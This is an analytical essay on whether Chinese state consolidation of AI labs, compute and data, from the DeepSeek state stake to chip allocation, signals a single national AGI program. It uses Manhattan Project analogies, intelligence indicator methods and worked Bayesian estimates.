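# State consolidation of AI labs and computing power as evidence of a national AGI program

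## Forms of state consolidation and the question they raise

In June 2026 DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company behind some of China's strongest AI models, took outside money for the first time. A Chinese state fund contributed about $150 million of the more than $7.4 billion raised, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, but it was the only outside investor with voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, interpreted the deal as the founder securing his hold on the company, while CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* argued that commercial partners now face two counterparties, the founder and Beijing.

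The deal is a small case of state consolidation, which here means any state action that brings separate AI labs, chips, data or researchers under fewer owners or under common direction. Governments merge companies, designate favored firms, buy shares and ration equipment for many reasons, most of them ordinary. An observer abroad has to judge whether such moves together form one state-run program to build artificial general intelligence, or whether industrial policy, scarcity, a market shakeout or security control explains them just as well. Most of the evidence comes from China in 2025 and 2026.

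### AGI, compute and training

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* uses roughly this definition. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, defined AGI much more strictly, as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

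The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, is also ambiguous, because it can mean either AGI or just general-purpose AI. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, argues that it was safe to read the term as general-purpose AI in documents from 2017, but that it no longer is. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, calls for exploring paths to AGI and lists general-purpose large models separately. But many of the Chinese scientists she cites expect AGI to come from robots that learn by acting in the physical world, so an official who funds "AGI" may be thinking of robotics and a shrinking workforce.

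An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, chips run the model on a batch of data, measure its errors, adjust each weight to reduce them, and repeat this over an enormous number of batches. A training run is one continuous job of this kind. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer users. Compute means the chips and data centers that do the arithmetic for training and inference, or the amount of arithmetic they supply.

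Training a frontier model, one meant to match the best in the world, takes far more computation than a handful of chips can do in a reasonable time. DeepSeek claimed to have used 2,048 Nvidia chips for R1, the model that made it well known in early 2025. *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence* (Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi, 2025) reports that figure alongside outside estimates that the company had access to many more. A two-month run on 2,048 chips would take a single chip about 340 years. The chips also cannot work independently. Each processes part of the batch, or holds part of the model if the whole is too big for one chip's memory, and they have to exchange results before the next step can start. Slow links therefore delay every chip, and a crash in one can stop the run. Inference is easier to spread across sites because one user's question does not depend on another's,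 so an operator can send each to whichever data center has room. A country can therefore own a great many chips, and even connect the buildings that house them, without being able to train one model on all of them.

### Six forms of consolidation

The forms below differ a good deal in how much control they give the state.

- In a forced merger, the state orders separate companies to become one. The clearest Chinese example comes from outside AI: in 2015 the government combined its two big train makers, CNR and CSR, into a single company, CRRC.
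- With a national-team designation, the state names a firm or group to carry a technology for the country. Chang and colleagues describe Huawei as the de facto leader of the "national team" in semiconductors.
- A state equity stake gives a government fund shares in a lab, with or without votes. The DeepSeek investment is one.
- Linked data centers have different owners but take computing jobs through a common system. China is building a nationwide grid of data centers and computing hubs, partly to use the land and renewable power of its inland provinces.
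- Under directed chip allocation, an authority decides which firms get scarce chips, or the factory lines that make them. Huawei had access to up to 70 percent of the capacity of SMIC, which in 2025 was the only Chinese manufacturer of advanced 7-nanometer chips, and other designers competed for what remained.
- Pooled data means common datasets on which several labs can train. The city of Beijing called for open training datasets in 2023, in measures that Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* describes; the same measures called for managing compute jointly across several cloud providers.

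Real cases are often milder than the definitions. Many Chinese cities give companies vouchers that cover part of their computing bills, typically 20 to 50 percent according to Chang and colleagues. Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan in vouchers a year. The vouchers steer compute toward AI developers, but each developer still decides what to train. The Huawei case is less clear, since a large share of a factory's output could reflect an official order, Huawei's close work with SMIC, or both.

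Private companies also concentrate resources, and the result can look like the state's work. Alibaba has reportedly invested in Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, three of China's leading model developers, and has paid for some of its stakes partly in cloud credits, which tie the startups to Alibaba's data centers. In The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty*, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, says she thinks the state fund is copying the big platforms by investing across the whole supply chain so that products such as DeepSeek's models fit Chinese chips. She calls it "naive" to see the DeepSeek stake as simple support for a national champion. On her account, the state is coordinating an ecosystem of firms, a much larger role than passive investment but still far from running a lab.

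### Which Chinese bodies can order what

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's central planning agency, drafts the five-year plans, reviews large investment projects and has a say over foreign capital. Lazarus (2026) reported in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* that in late April 2026 the NDRC told Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American money in funding rounds without government clearance. Such an instruction restricts who may own a lab without dictating what the lab builds.

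The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees manufacturing and telecommunications, where it issues licenses, backs technical standards and promotes favored technologies. At a meeting in June 2025, it directed the industrial system to "coordinate the layout" of general and industry-specific large models. Jamestown Foundation treats this as a sign that AGI had entered national industrial strategy. But the phrase can mean different things. The 15th Five-Year Plan uses the same words, at least in translation, about computing infrastructure, and DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* finds that their purpose there is to stop local officials from wasting money on data centers that nobody needs.

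The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) acts as the shareholder of the central enterprises, which are companies owned by the central government, including the three big telecom carriers. It can set targets for their managers and, with the cabinet's approval, merge them. Such mergers are routine. DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance are private companies, so SASAC has no such power over them, and the state would need some other means to force two private labs to merge.

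The National Data Administration, set up under the NDRC in 2023, is in charge of China's data policy and leads the attempt to unify the country's fragmented data market. It works through rules, standards and pilot programs.

Local governments freely use land, subsidies and investment funds to support AI companies. The city of Liuzhou put 200 million yuan into UBTECH, a Shenzhen-based robot maker, to bring its machines into local car supply chains, according to the research institute Harvard D3. Local governments can also be heavy-handed. According to Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, screened investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters to leave its staff alone, and some employees had to surrender their passports. But provinces and cities compete for AI companies and for Beijing's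 approval, which produces duplication on a large scale. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 80 percent of newly built computing resources stood unused.

The central agencies are also rivals. Singer and Sheehan point out that Chinese officials judge an agency's standing partly by the order in which agencies sign a major regulation, and that this ranking affects budgets and careers. An announcement by one agency may be as much an attempt to gain authority as part of an agreed national plan.

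### How much state direction is normal

Singer and Sheehan divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four eras. The first began with a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and lasted until early 2020. Regulation was light, the Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated policy, and local governments competed to build AI hubs. They drew on a system of government venture funds that had grown by an average of 238 funds a year between 2013 and 2018. The second era, from 2020 to late 2022, was a crackdown. The state fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, state entities took seats on the boards of some technology companies, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, became the dominant agency. The third era began when ChatGPT showed how far Chinese developers had fallen behind. The economy was also weak, and the government relaxed its controls. Regulators softened their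 draft rules on generative AI after companies and scholars objected, and the NDRC gained influence. The fourth era began with the release of DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025. Officials regained confidence and brought back some controls. Venture funding for Chinese AI startups fell by nearly half year on year in the first quarter, and state-owned companies and local governments stepped in to promote adoption.

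Given this history, a state fund among a lab's shareholders is not very surprising. Lazarus cites figures from PitchBook, a financial data company, that put the number of Chinese AI deals with government-linked investors at fewer than 10 a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. That rise could come from a central AGI program, or just as easily from the departure of private and American investors, who were leaving over the same years for their own reasons.

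Specialists who have read the policy documents closely still disagree about what they imply. In autumn 2025, Jamestown Foundation concluded that Beijing had tied frontier research and everyday applications into a "single, state-directed project". Qian describes "a bottom-up movement", in which scientists and companies interested in AGI present their research in the state's language and slowly gain influence at the top. Her reading seems to fit imitative local documents better, and it also explains why AGI appears in the body of the Five-Year Plan but not in its executive summary. Jamestown Foundation relies on inference for its most important point. The passages it quotes from the cabinet's August 2025 "AI+" policy concern software agents, scientific models and industrial upgrading, which it calls "AGI-adjacent". They show that the leadership wants advanced AI throughout the economy, but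 not whether anyone has put the labs under one command.

### Who needs the answer, and what errors cost

Intelligence services have to decide whether to search for one hidden program or follow a dozen companies. The answer also affects which customers export-control officials treat as dangerous. If Chinese labs all feed one program, a chip that any of them obtains helps that program. If the labs are rivals, controls on particular military users may achieve more. The US-China commission's 2026 report, summarized in UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, describes Chinese companies using Nvidia chips remotely through data centers in Malaysia and other countries. The Commerce Department has issued a rule meant to block this practice.

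Leaders of American labs cite Chinese competition when they argue for speed. OpenAI, for example, has claimed that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* quotes that claim in setting out the debate over whether China is racing at all. The number of programs also matters to arms-control negotiators. A government that runs a single program can promise to stop it, but if many labs are competing, the government must first be able to make them comply, and inspectors would have many more sites to visit.

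A mistaken belief that a country has a national AGI program can start the race it warns of. In 2024 the US-China commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, and one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the commission's 793-page report, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Alarm has also shaped policy that did take effect. An article in The Wire China on American AI strategy says the Biden administration's chip controls were reportedly motivated in part by the wish to secure an AGI lead over China. Chang and colleagues argue that those controls reinforced Beijing's conviction that dependence on foreign technology is a security risk. State funding for chips then increased, and Huawei's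 role grew. An observer who had forgotten the controls could mistake both changes for signs of a secret program.

How much harm one expects from missing a real program depends heavily on what one believes about AGI. Many in Washington hold that the first country to reach it would gain a lasting, perhaps permanent, lead. If they are right, the mistake could not be repaired later. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions that thesis. If it is wrong, the losses would be smaller but still serious: chips sold to the wrong buyers, safety talks held with people who have no authority over the work, and little warning of a sudden advance.

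Let *p* be the probability that a single national effort exists, *F* the harm from acting against one that does not, and *M* the harm from failing to act against one that does. Acting is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or when *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent. If a miss is nine times as harmful, it falls to 10 percent. Two officials can therefore agree that the probability is 20 percent and still give opposite advice, because only one of them believes in a permanent lead and so assigns a larger *M*. A large *M* could have justified the commission in recommending precautions on thin evidence, but it could not justify Helberg's flat statement that China was racing, because that is a claim about *p*.

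## What a single national AGI effort would look like

A single national AGI effort is a program in which the state directs most of a country's frontier AI resources to one organization or plan whose aim is AGI. Neither official enthusiasm for AGI nor strict regulation of the labs meets this definition. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb during the Second World War, and analysts can use its organization as a guide to what to look for.

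### Five features

The bomb program was weak at first. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government formed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research money. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, tells this history in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, and dates the full-scale effort to December 1941. The next year the Army put General Leslie Groves in charge of research that universities had until then run separately. Physicists moved to a secret laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and most of Congress knew nothing about the project. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) notes that a special priority rating, AAA, required suppliers to serve the project first.

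With AI labs in place of physics departments and chips in place of uranium, the same arrangement would have five features:

- One command over rival labs. A single authority can tell organizations that used to compete what to work on.
- Most frontier-grade compute reserved for one program. This means chips good enough to train a leading model, which are a small part of all the processors in a country.
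- Researchers moved into the program, whether by transfer, loan or pressure.
- Rival frontier training stopped or subordinated. Other labs give up their largest training runs or do pieces of the program's work.
- Results closed to outsiders, including domestic labs that have no part in the program.

A national AGI program can include private companies, just as the Manhattan Project contracted DuPont to build and run the plutonium reactors at Hanford. It can also pursue several technical routes at once. General Groves, the Manhattan Project's director, funded different ways of enriching uranium, as well as plutonium production, because nobody knew which would work. The Manhattan Project was still a single project because Groves could shut down one line of work and give its people and materials to another.

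Secrecy makes a national AGI effort harder to detect, though it can also leave evidence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he concluded that they were working on a bomb.

### The program in two scenarios

Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs to "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his) and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the government might run the project without owning it, either by contracting with the labs, as the Pentagon does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or by forming a joint venture with them and the big cloud companies. His main reason was security, since he thought no startup could protect its model weights from Chinese spies.

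*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the eight major predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to grade. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade, which matters here because publishing models is the opposite of keeping results closed. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* accepts Aschenbrenner's premises about the technology but disputes that a state takeover follows from them.

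The most detailed account of a Chinese program is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional month-by-month account of the race to AGI based partly on about 25 tabletop exercises. In the scenario, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI-relevant compute in mid-2026, and its best lab, a fictional company called DeepCent, is about six months behind the American leader. The General Secretary then begins to nationalize AI research. At first the companies share only ideas while they finish existing work. By the end of the year they share model weights and divide tasks among their data centers, so that one campus might train a new model while another produces synthetic data. The best researchers eventually join a collective led by DeepCent. A Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant provides them with a huge data center and secure housing.

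The collective uses almost 50 percent of China's AI-relevant compute at this stage, and over 80 percent of new chips go to the zone, rising to over 90 percent by the end of the year. According to the paper, the figures are not higher because much of the existing compute runs recommendation algorithms and other services or sits in small clusters far apart, and because some companies have already secured large chip orders that they do not want to give up.

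By February 2027 the zone holds 40 percent of the country's compute, cut off from outside networks. China's compute has doubled since early 2026, so about half of it is new, and the zone has 80 percent of that half, or 40 percent of the total. An analyst tracking new deliveries would therefore detect such a program long before one tracking total installed compute, because the zone still holds less than half of China's compute more than half a year after the program began.

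None of this is evidence that China has such a program, and the dates deserve little weight. *AI 2027* explained in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 had been its most likely year for AGI, while the median estimates behind it were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had run at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. A real program could follow the same pattern and start a year or two later.

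### What a state would gain by pooling compute

In 2024, the US-China commission called for a Manhattan-style program. This led Berg and Ho, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, to ask how large a training run the United States could manage if it pooled private compute and spent as heavily as it did on the Apollo program. They estimated that a run could reach 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations (FLOP) by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest run known when they published in July 2025.

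They calculated it in two ways. Apollo-era spending on NASA peaked at about 0.8 percent of GDP, twice the Manhattan Project's peak share, which would now be about $244 billion a year. They assumed three years of such spending, with 80 percent going to hardware. A dollar of hardware buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second in the first year, and 30 percent more in each year after that. The chips then run for 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, in a lower-precision format that doubles the rate:

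0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × (2.44 × 10¹¹) × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

The other method extrapolates Nvidia's revenue from American customers. It gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a standard unit, which is enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average but less than the gas-fired capacity companies already planned to install in 2027.

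These are generous assumptions. Berg and Ho take money and political support for granted. They acknowledge that a war over Taiwan could interrupt the supply of chips and that labs need time for test runs before each jump in scale. Most of the increase comes from buying more chips. Pooling alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, which they think would bring progress forward by about a year.

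They made no estimate for China, but the reasoning behind the pooling figure applies to any country. If the largest lab has a share *s* of a country's frontier compute, pooling can multiply that lab's compute by at most 1/*s*. A country whose chips are spread across many labs therefore has more to gain than one with a dominant lab, if the chips can work together.

### One project or several

A government might still prefer several projects. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively argues against a single project for the United States and its allies. Pooled compute would speed up the work, but bureaucracy and the loss of competition would slow it down. One project would be easier to guard, though foreign spies would also try harder to get in. China might centralize in response, perhaps faster than the West could. The paper's main objection is that a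 single project would concentrate power. With no competing labs, few outsiders would have the skill to expose misconduct, and the government could later remove any checks written into the project.

China's government would presumably weigh these points differently, because concentrated state power is less of an objection there. But a slow, bureaucratic lab would be as much of a problem in China as in the United States. A government may therefore take AGI seriously without merging its labs.

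State control also comes in many degrees short of a takeover. *Soft Nationalization*, a paper on how the US government might come to control AI labs, calls Manhattan-style accounts "unrealistic and reductive" and predicts that the government will tighten its control gradually. A co-author later added that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it, and that Washington probably wants only certain kinds of control. R Street, an American think tank that favors free markets, uses "hard" nationalization for outright ownership and "soft" for equity stakes and partnerships, and it rejects both. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the outcome in both countries depends on how their governments perceive the risk and on leaps in the technology. A state could have the power to veto every model release while ten labs still trained separate models,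 which would not be a single effort.

### Four rival explanations

Industrial policy aims to promote growth and spread AI through the economy. Hangzhou, for example, has offered computing vouchers worth up to $1.1 million each, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, and pays companies 1 million yuan for making a model open source. The open-source payment is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep results from outsiders.

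In a response to scarcity, officials or companies share and ration chips because there are too few. Alvin Wang Graylin, a contributor to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), describes China's compute shortage as something its AI industry has learned to manage. In a market shakeout, weak companies run out of money and stronger ones buy them or hire their staff. Under security control, the state protects valuable technology and people from foreigners, as Zhejiang authorities did with DeepSeek's investors and staff.

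The table sets out what an analyst should expect to see under each explanation.

| Feature | Single effort | Industrial policy | Response to scarcity | Market shakeout | Security control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One command over rival labs | One body assigns research to all of them | Agencies set broad targets; labs choose their own models | Common rules for shared chips only | Managers run the firms they have bought | Officials restrict investors, travel and exports, but not research plans |
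| Most frontier compute reserved | Most new chips go to one program | Subsidies spread chips over many firms and regions | Several users get rations, which grow with supply | The richest firms buy the most | No single recipient; officials may bar certain suppliers or customers |
| Researchers moved | The state sends them to one organization | Many cities compete to attract them | Little movement | They go to surviving firms for pay | They stay put, and leaving becomes harder |
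| Rival training stopped | Even labs with money and chips stop or take assigned work | It continues, with much duplication | Labs without chips delay it, then resume | Failing labs stop; strong ones continue | It continues under review |
| Results closed | Labs share with each other and close to everyone else | Mostly open, to encourage adoption | No clear prediction | Firms close what they can sell | Closed to foreigners, and often between labs too |

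The best way to tell the four explanations apart is to look at why a lab stopped training. Abandoning its largest model for lack of money fits a shakeout, and doing so for lack of chips fits scarcity. But none of the four fits well if a lab with plenty of both stops on official instructions and starts work on part of another lab's model. Secrecy is less useful evidence, because security officials and commercial managers both have reasons to stop publication. Rival labs showing each other their weights and methods would be more useful evidence than secrecy, since ordinary security control gives them no reason to do that.

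The four explanations probably operate together in China. A country with too few chips, failing startups and nervous security officials will show every feature to some degree. In a single effort, the features have to converge on the same organization. Chips rationed to Huawei, researchers leaving a failed startup for Alibaba and travel limits at DeepSeek would not amount to one program. How much any of these signs should change an estimate depends on the sign's likelihood ratio, which is its probability if a single effort exists divided by its probability if none does.

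### Whether Beijing is seeking AGI

The Jamestown Foundation bases its case for a state-directed AGI project on several official acts. The 2017 national AI plan listed general AI theory among its research targets. In 2020, the Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology backed a new institute for general AI, known as BIGAI. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI. Other analysts point out that Chinese policy heavily emphasizes practical uses. The Jamestown Foundation replies that the two goals support each other, because applications bring in money and political legitimacy while frontier research gives the state control over the core technology.

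That reply is reasonable, since a government can want both, but it makes the claim difficult to test. If plans for frontier research and plans for factory software both count as evidence of an AGI strategy, it is hard to think of an AI policy that would count as evidence against one.

American Affairs argues that the central government has not yet settled on one approach. The heads of Moonshot and Zhipu expect to reach AGI by making language models larger, while others put their hopes in robotics. Perhaps the most influential view in policy is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, whose benefits go to whoever finds the best uses for it. The cabinet's "AI+" plan fits this view, with targets of 70 percent integration of AI in six key areas by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu 2026) describes the system as "managed pluralism" and quotes an official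 slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The state plans the energy, data centers, chips and training of specialists, and companies compete using these resources.

Part of this dispute comes from conflating whether China's leaders want AGI with whether they have organized one program to build it. Jamestown Foundation's documents bear mainly on the first question. Shanghai's AGI program of April 2025, for example, lists five subfields, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. One project can include several routes, as with Groves and his uranium plants, but only if someone has the authority to close one and move its resources to another. Jamestown Foundation identifies no office with that authority over the labs. On the other side, American Affairs allows that party officials may now be taking superintelligence seriously, and the state could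 end the pluralism it manages. The two accounts are compatible if Beijing wants AGI, among other things, and has so far left the labs to compete for it.

### Why consolidation proves little by itself

The state could consolidate AI labs without creating a single national effort. For example, it could merge two struggling model developers, as it merged the train makers. The merged company would have one management but no priority access to the country's chips, and DeepSeek and Alibaba would keep training their own models.

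The government could run a single AGI effort without a merger, state shareholding or national-team announcement. It could choose one strong lab, leave its ownership alone, steer new chips to it through ordinary-looking cloud contracts and tell its staff to stop publishing. One of the hypothetical futures in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* is a "black-box" case, in which a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos stays inside labs and ministries and outsiders hear only rumors.

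Such a lab would amount to a single national effort if it took most of the new frontier chips and other labs had to give up their largest training runs. If it used a tenth of the chips while everyone else trained freely, it would be a secret state AGI program, and possibly a dangerous one, but most of the five features would be missing. An analyst who finds them missing can report that the country has not put its labs under one program, but cannot rule out that the state has its own AGI project.

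## How much a sign of consolidation should change an estimate

After the Second World War, American intelligence agencies had to judge from scattered signs whether the Soviet Union was about to attack. In about 1948 they began listing the steps a country would probably take before starting a war. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) explains how analysts built these indicator lists and what they could expect from them. Cynthia Grabo worked on attack warning for the US government from 1949 to 1980, and wrote the book as a classified textbook in the early 1970s.

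The items on indicator lists came from logic and long precedent, from the military doctrine of the country in question, and from its behavior in recent crises. Grabo thought theory could not replace the evidence from recent crises. After the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, for example, analysts refined their Soviet lists to match what the armies had done. The five features of a national AGI effort also form an indicator list, but a weaker one. They come from logic and the Manhattan Project because no country is known to have organized such an effort for AGI.

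Grabo cautioned that ticking off items on a list had never produced a warning. She judged each item by how often it had happened in peacetime, including in crises that ended without a war. A partial mobilization could be an exercise, but governments almost never give field commanders authority over nuclear weapons unless they are preparing to fight. The same test works for consolidation. Government-linked investors now join so many Chinese AI deals that one more is ordinary, but it would be very unusual for a healthy lab to give up its largest model on official instructions.

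### Evidence that fits every explanation

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who wrote about the psychology of analysis, made a similar point with the example of a fever. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill, but so many illnesses cause one that it hardly helps a doctor choose among them. Likewise, an analyst can't use evidence that is consistent with every hypothesis to tell them apart, however much of it there is.

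Heuer built this idea into a technique called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The analyst makes a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst drops items that fit every hypothesis and ranks the hypotheses by how little evidence contradicts them. Supporting evidence doesn't count at this stage, because people find support for their favorite explanation too easily.

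In a 2000 paper cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), Air Force sergeant Robert Folker compared the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) with less formal approaches and found that ACH had a significant advantage. Later research has been much less favorable. *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers six experiments and concludes that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgments and may even make them worse. It advises intelligence agencies not to make the technique compulsory.

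*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes an experiment that shows what can go wrong. The experiment randomly assigned 50 practicing British intelligence analysts either to use analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), after half a day of training, or to work however they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four fictitious tribes a captive belonged to, given the size of each tribe, twelve facts about the captive, and how common each trait was in each tribe.

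Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH picked the most likely tribe, compared with 8 of the 24 counted in the group that worked in their own way. ACH encouraged some good habits, with 15 of its users checking how far their conclusion depended on particular items, compared with only one analyst in the other group. But only 3 of the 25 ACH users took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 in the other group. The experiment partly tested the training, since only five ACH users ranked the tribes by contradicting evidence alone, as the method requires.

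Neglecting tribe size matters a great deal here. The Acanda made up 5 percent of the population and the Conda 30 percent. After all twelve facts, the correct probabilities were 8 percent for the Acanda and 46 percent for the Conda, assuming the facts were independent. Both probabilities rose by a little more than half, so the evidence fitted the two tribes about equally well, and the Conda were more probable only because there were more of them. A single national AGI effort could be like the Acanda in that it might fit everything an analyst sees and still be unlikely, because such efforts are rare.

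### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines the rarity of a hypothesis with the strength of the evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 5 percent means odds of 1 to 19, or about 0.053. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates for China. Suppose an analyst puts the probability of a single effort at 5 percent, then learns that a state fund has bought into a leading lab. She thinks the purchase had a probability of 0.9 if there is a single effort and 0.6 if there isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5, so the odds rise from about 0.053 to 0.079 and the probability rises to about 7 percent. Her estimate barely changes because the purchase was likely even without a single effort.

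Suppose she learns that a healthy lab has stopped its largest training run on official instructions and started work on part of a rival's model. She gives this a probability of 0.5 if there is a single national program and 0.02 otherwise, a ratio of 25. This sign alone would raise her estimate from 5 percent to about 57 percent. If it is independent of the fund's purchase, the two together raise it to about 66 percent. The second sign is less likely than the first even if a program exists, but it is much stronger evidence because it would hardly ever happen without one.

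### Counting one cause several times

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that once the analyst knows whether a program exists, one sign does not make another more likely. Signs of consolidation often are not independent. A chip shortage could lead officials to ration chips, cities to share data centers, weak labs to merge and a telecom carrier to rent out its spare processors. If the analyst gives each of these four signs a ratio of 1.5 and treats them as independent, the combined ratio is 1.5⁴, or about 5.1, and her estimate rises from 5 percent to 21 percent. If the shortage caused all four, so that they always appear together, they count as one sign and her estimate should rise only to about 7 percent.

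Even 7 percent may be too high. If she already knew about the shortage, and it would have produced all four signs with or without a program, the ratio is 1 and her estimate should stay at 5 percent.

Double counting can change a decision. An official who thinks a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm would act once the estimate passes 10 percent. The error raises the estimate above that threshold, although the analyst has learned almost nothing about a program.

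Most real signs are partly dependent on one another, so an analyst should estimate how probable each new sign is given the signs already counted. Once she knows that officials are rationing chips, she should expect labs to share data centers, so the sharing deserves a likelihood ratio close to 1. Similarly, five news articles that rely on one anonymous official are one piece of evidence.

### Choosing the starting estimate

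To choose a base rate, an analyst picks a set of comparable cases, called a reference class, and counts how many turned out to be single national efforts. Several classes look reasonable, but they give different rates. Single programs would be very rare among all the cases in which a government named favored technology firms and subsidized them. The rate would be far higher if the class were great powers that believed a new technology would decide wars, because nuclear weapons programs would make up much of it.

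The choice of base rate depends partly on whether a country's leaders see AGI as a decisive weapon or a useful technology, and specialists on China disagree about how its leaders see it. People also tend to overestimate the rate because many books cover the Manhattan Project, while few cover programs that governments considered but never organized.

A count of zero does not justify a starting estimate of zero. A simple correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases. If an analyst finds that none of 20 comparable cases involved a single effort, the rule gives a starting estimate of 1/22, or about 4.5 percent.

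Because the reference class is disputable, it makes sense to try several starting estimates. The table uses the two signs from the example above.

| Starting estimate | After the weak sign (ratio 1.5) | After the strong sign (ratio 25) | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 20% | 27% |
| 5% | 7% | 57% | 66% |
| 20% | 27% | 86% | 90% |

Suppose one person puts the chance of a national AGI program at 1 percent and another puts it at 20 percent. If a state fund buys shares in a lab, they will still disagree, and neither will have a good reason to adopt the other's view. But a strong sign of consolidation should make both of them take the possibility seriously.

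The starting estimate must leave out any evidence the analyst plans to count later. An analyst who starts at 20 percent because the state has been buying into labs, and then applies a likelihood ratio for those purchases, has counted them twice.

### Missing signs and deception

If finding a sign would raise the estimate, looking for it properly and not finding it must lower the estimate. In the example, the strong sign would be absent with probability 0.5 under a single effort and 0.98 otherwise, so its absence lowers the estimate from 5 percent to about 2.6 percent. This assumes that the analyst would have noticed the sign if it were there. If outsiders would learn of such an order only one time in five, hearing of none lowers the estimate only to about 4.5 percent. Grabo asked analysts to distinguish these two situations, and to avoid the phrase "we have no evidence that" when they were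 unlikely to have received any.

A state may also mislead observers on purpose. Grabo distinguishes ordinary security, which hides things, from deception, which leads an observer to a false conclusion. By this distinction, taking DeepSeek employees' passports is security. Deception includes cover stories, such as the Soviet claim in the summer of 1968 that the troops gathering to invade Czechoslovakia were on exercises.

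A hidden AGI program could leave rival labs open as cover, letting them publish models while the main work happened elsewhere. Suppose rival labs would stay open with probability 0.95 if there were no program, 0.2 under a program without cover and 0.9 under a program with cover. If no program would use cover, seeing open labs would lower the estimated probability of a program from 5 percent to about 1 percent. If a third of programs would use cover, it would lower the estimate to about 2 percent. Possible deception makes open labs weaker evidence against a program, but seeing them should still lower the estimate.

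This kind of cover also takes chips away from the program. If rival labs keep enough chips to train real frontier models, the program no longer controls most of the country's frontier compute. Easier deceptions are more likely, such as letting labs publish small models or telling foreign visitors that no program exists. A government can also exaggerate, announcing a national AGI plan to impress rivals when little has changed inside the labs. Chip deliveries and canceled training runs deserve more weight than announcements because they are harder to fake.

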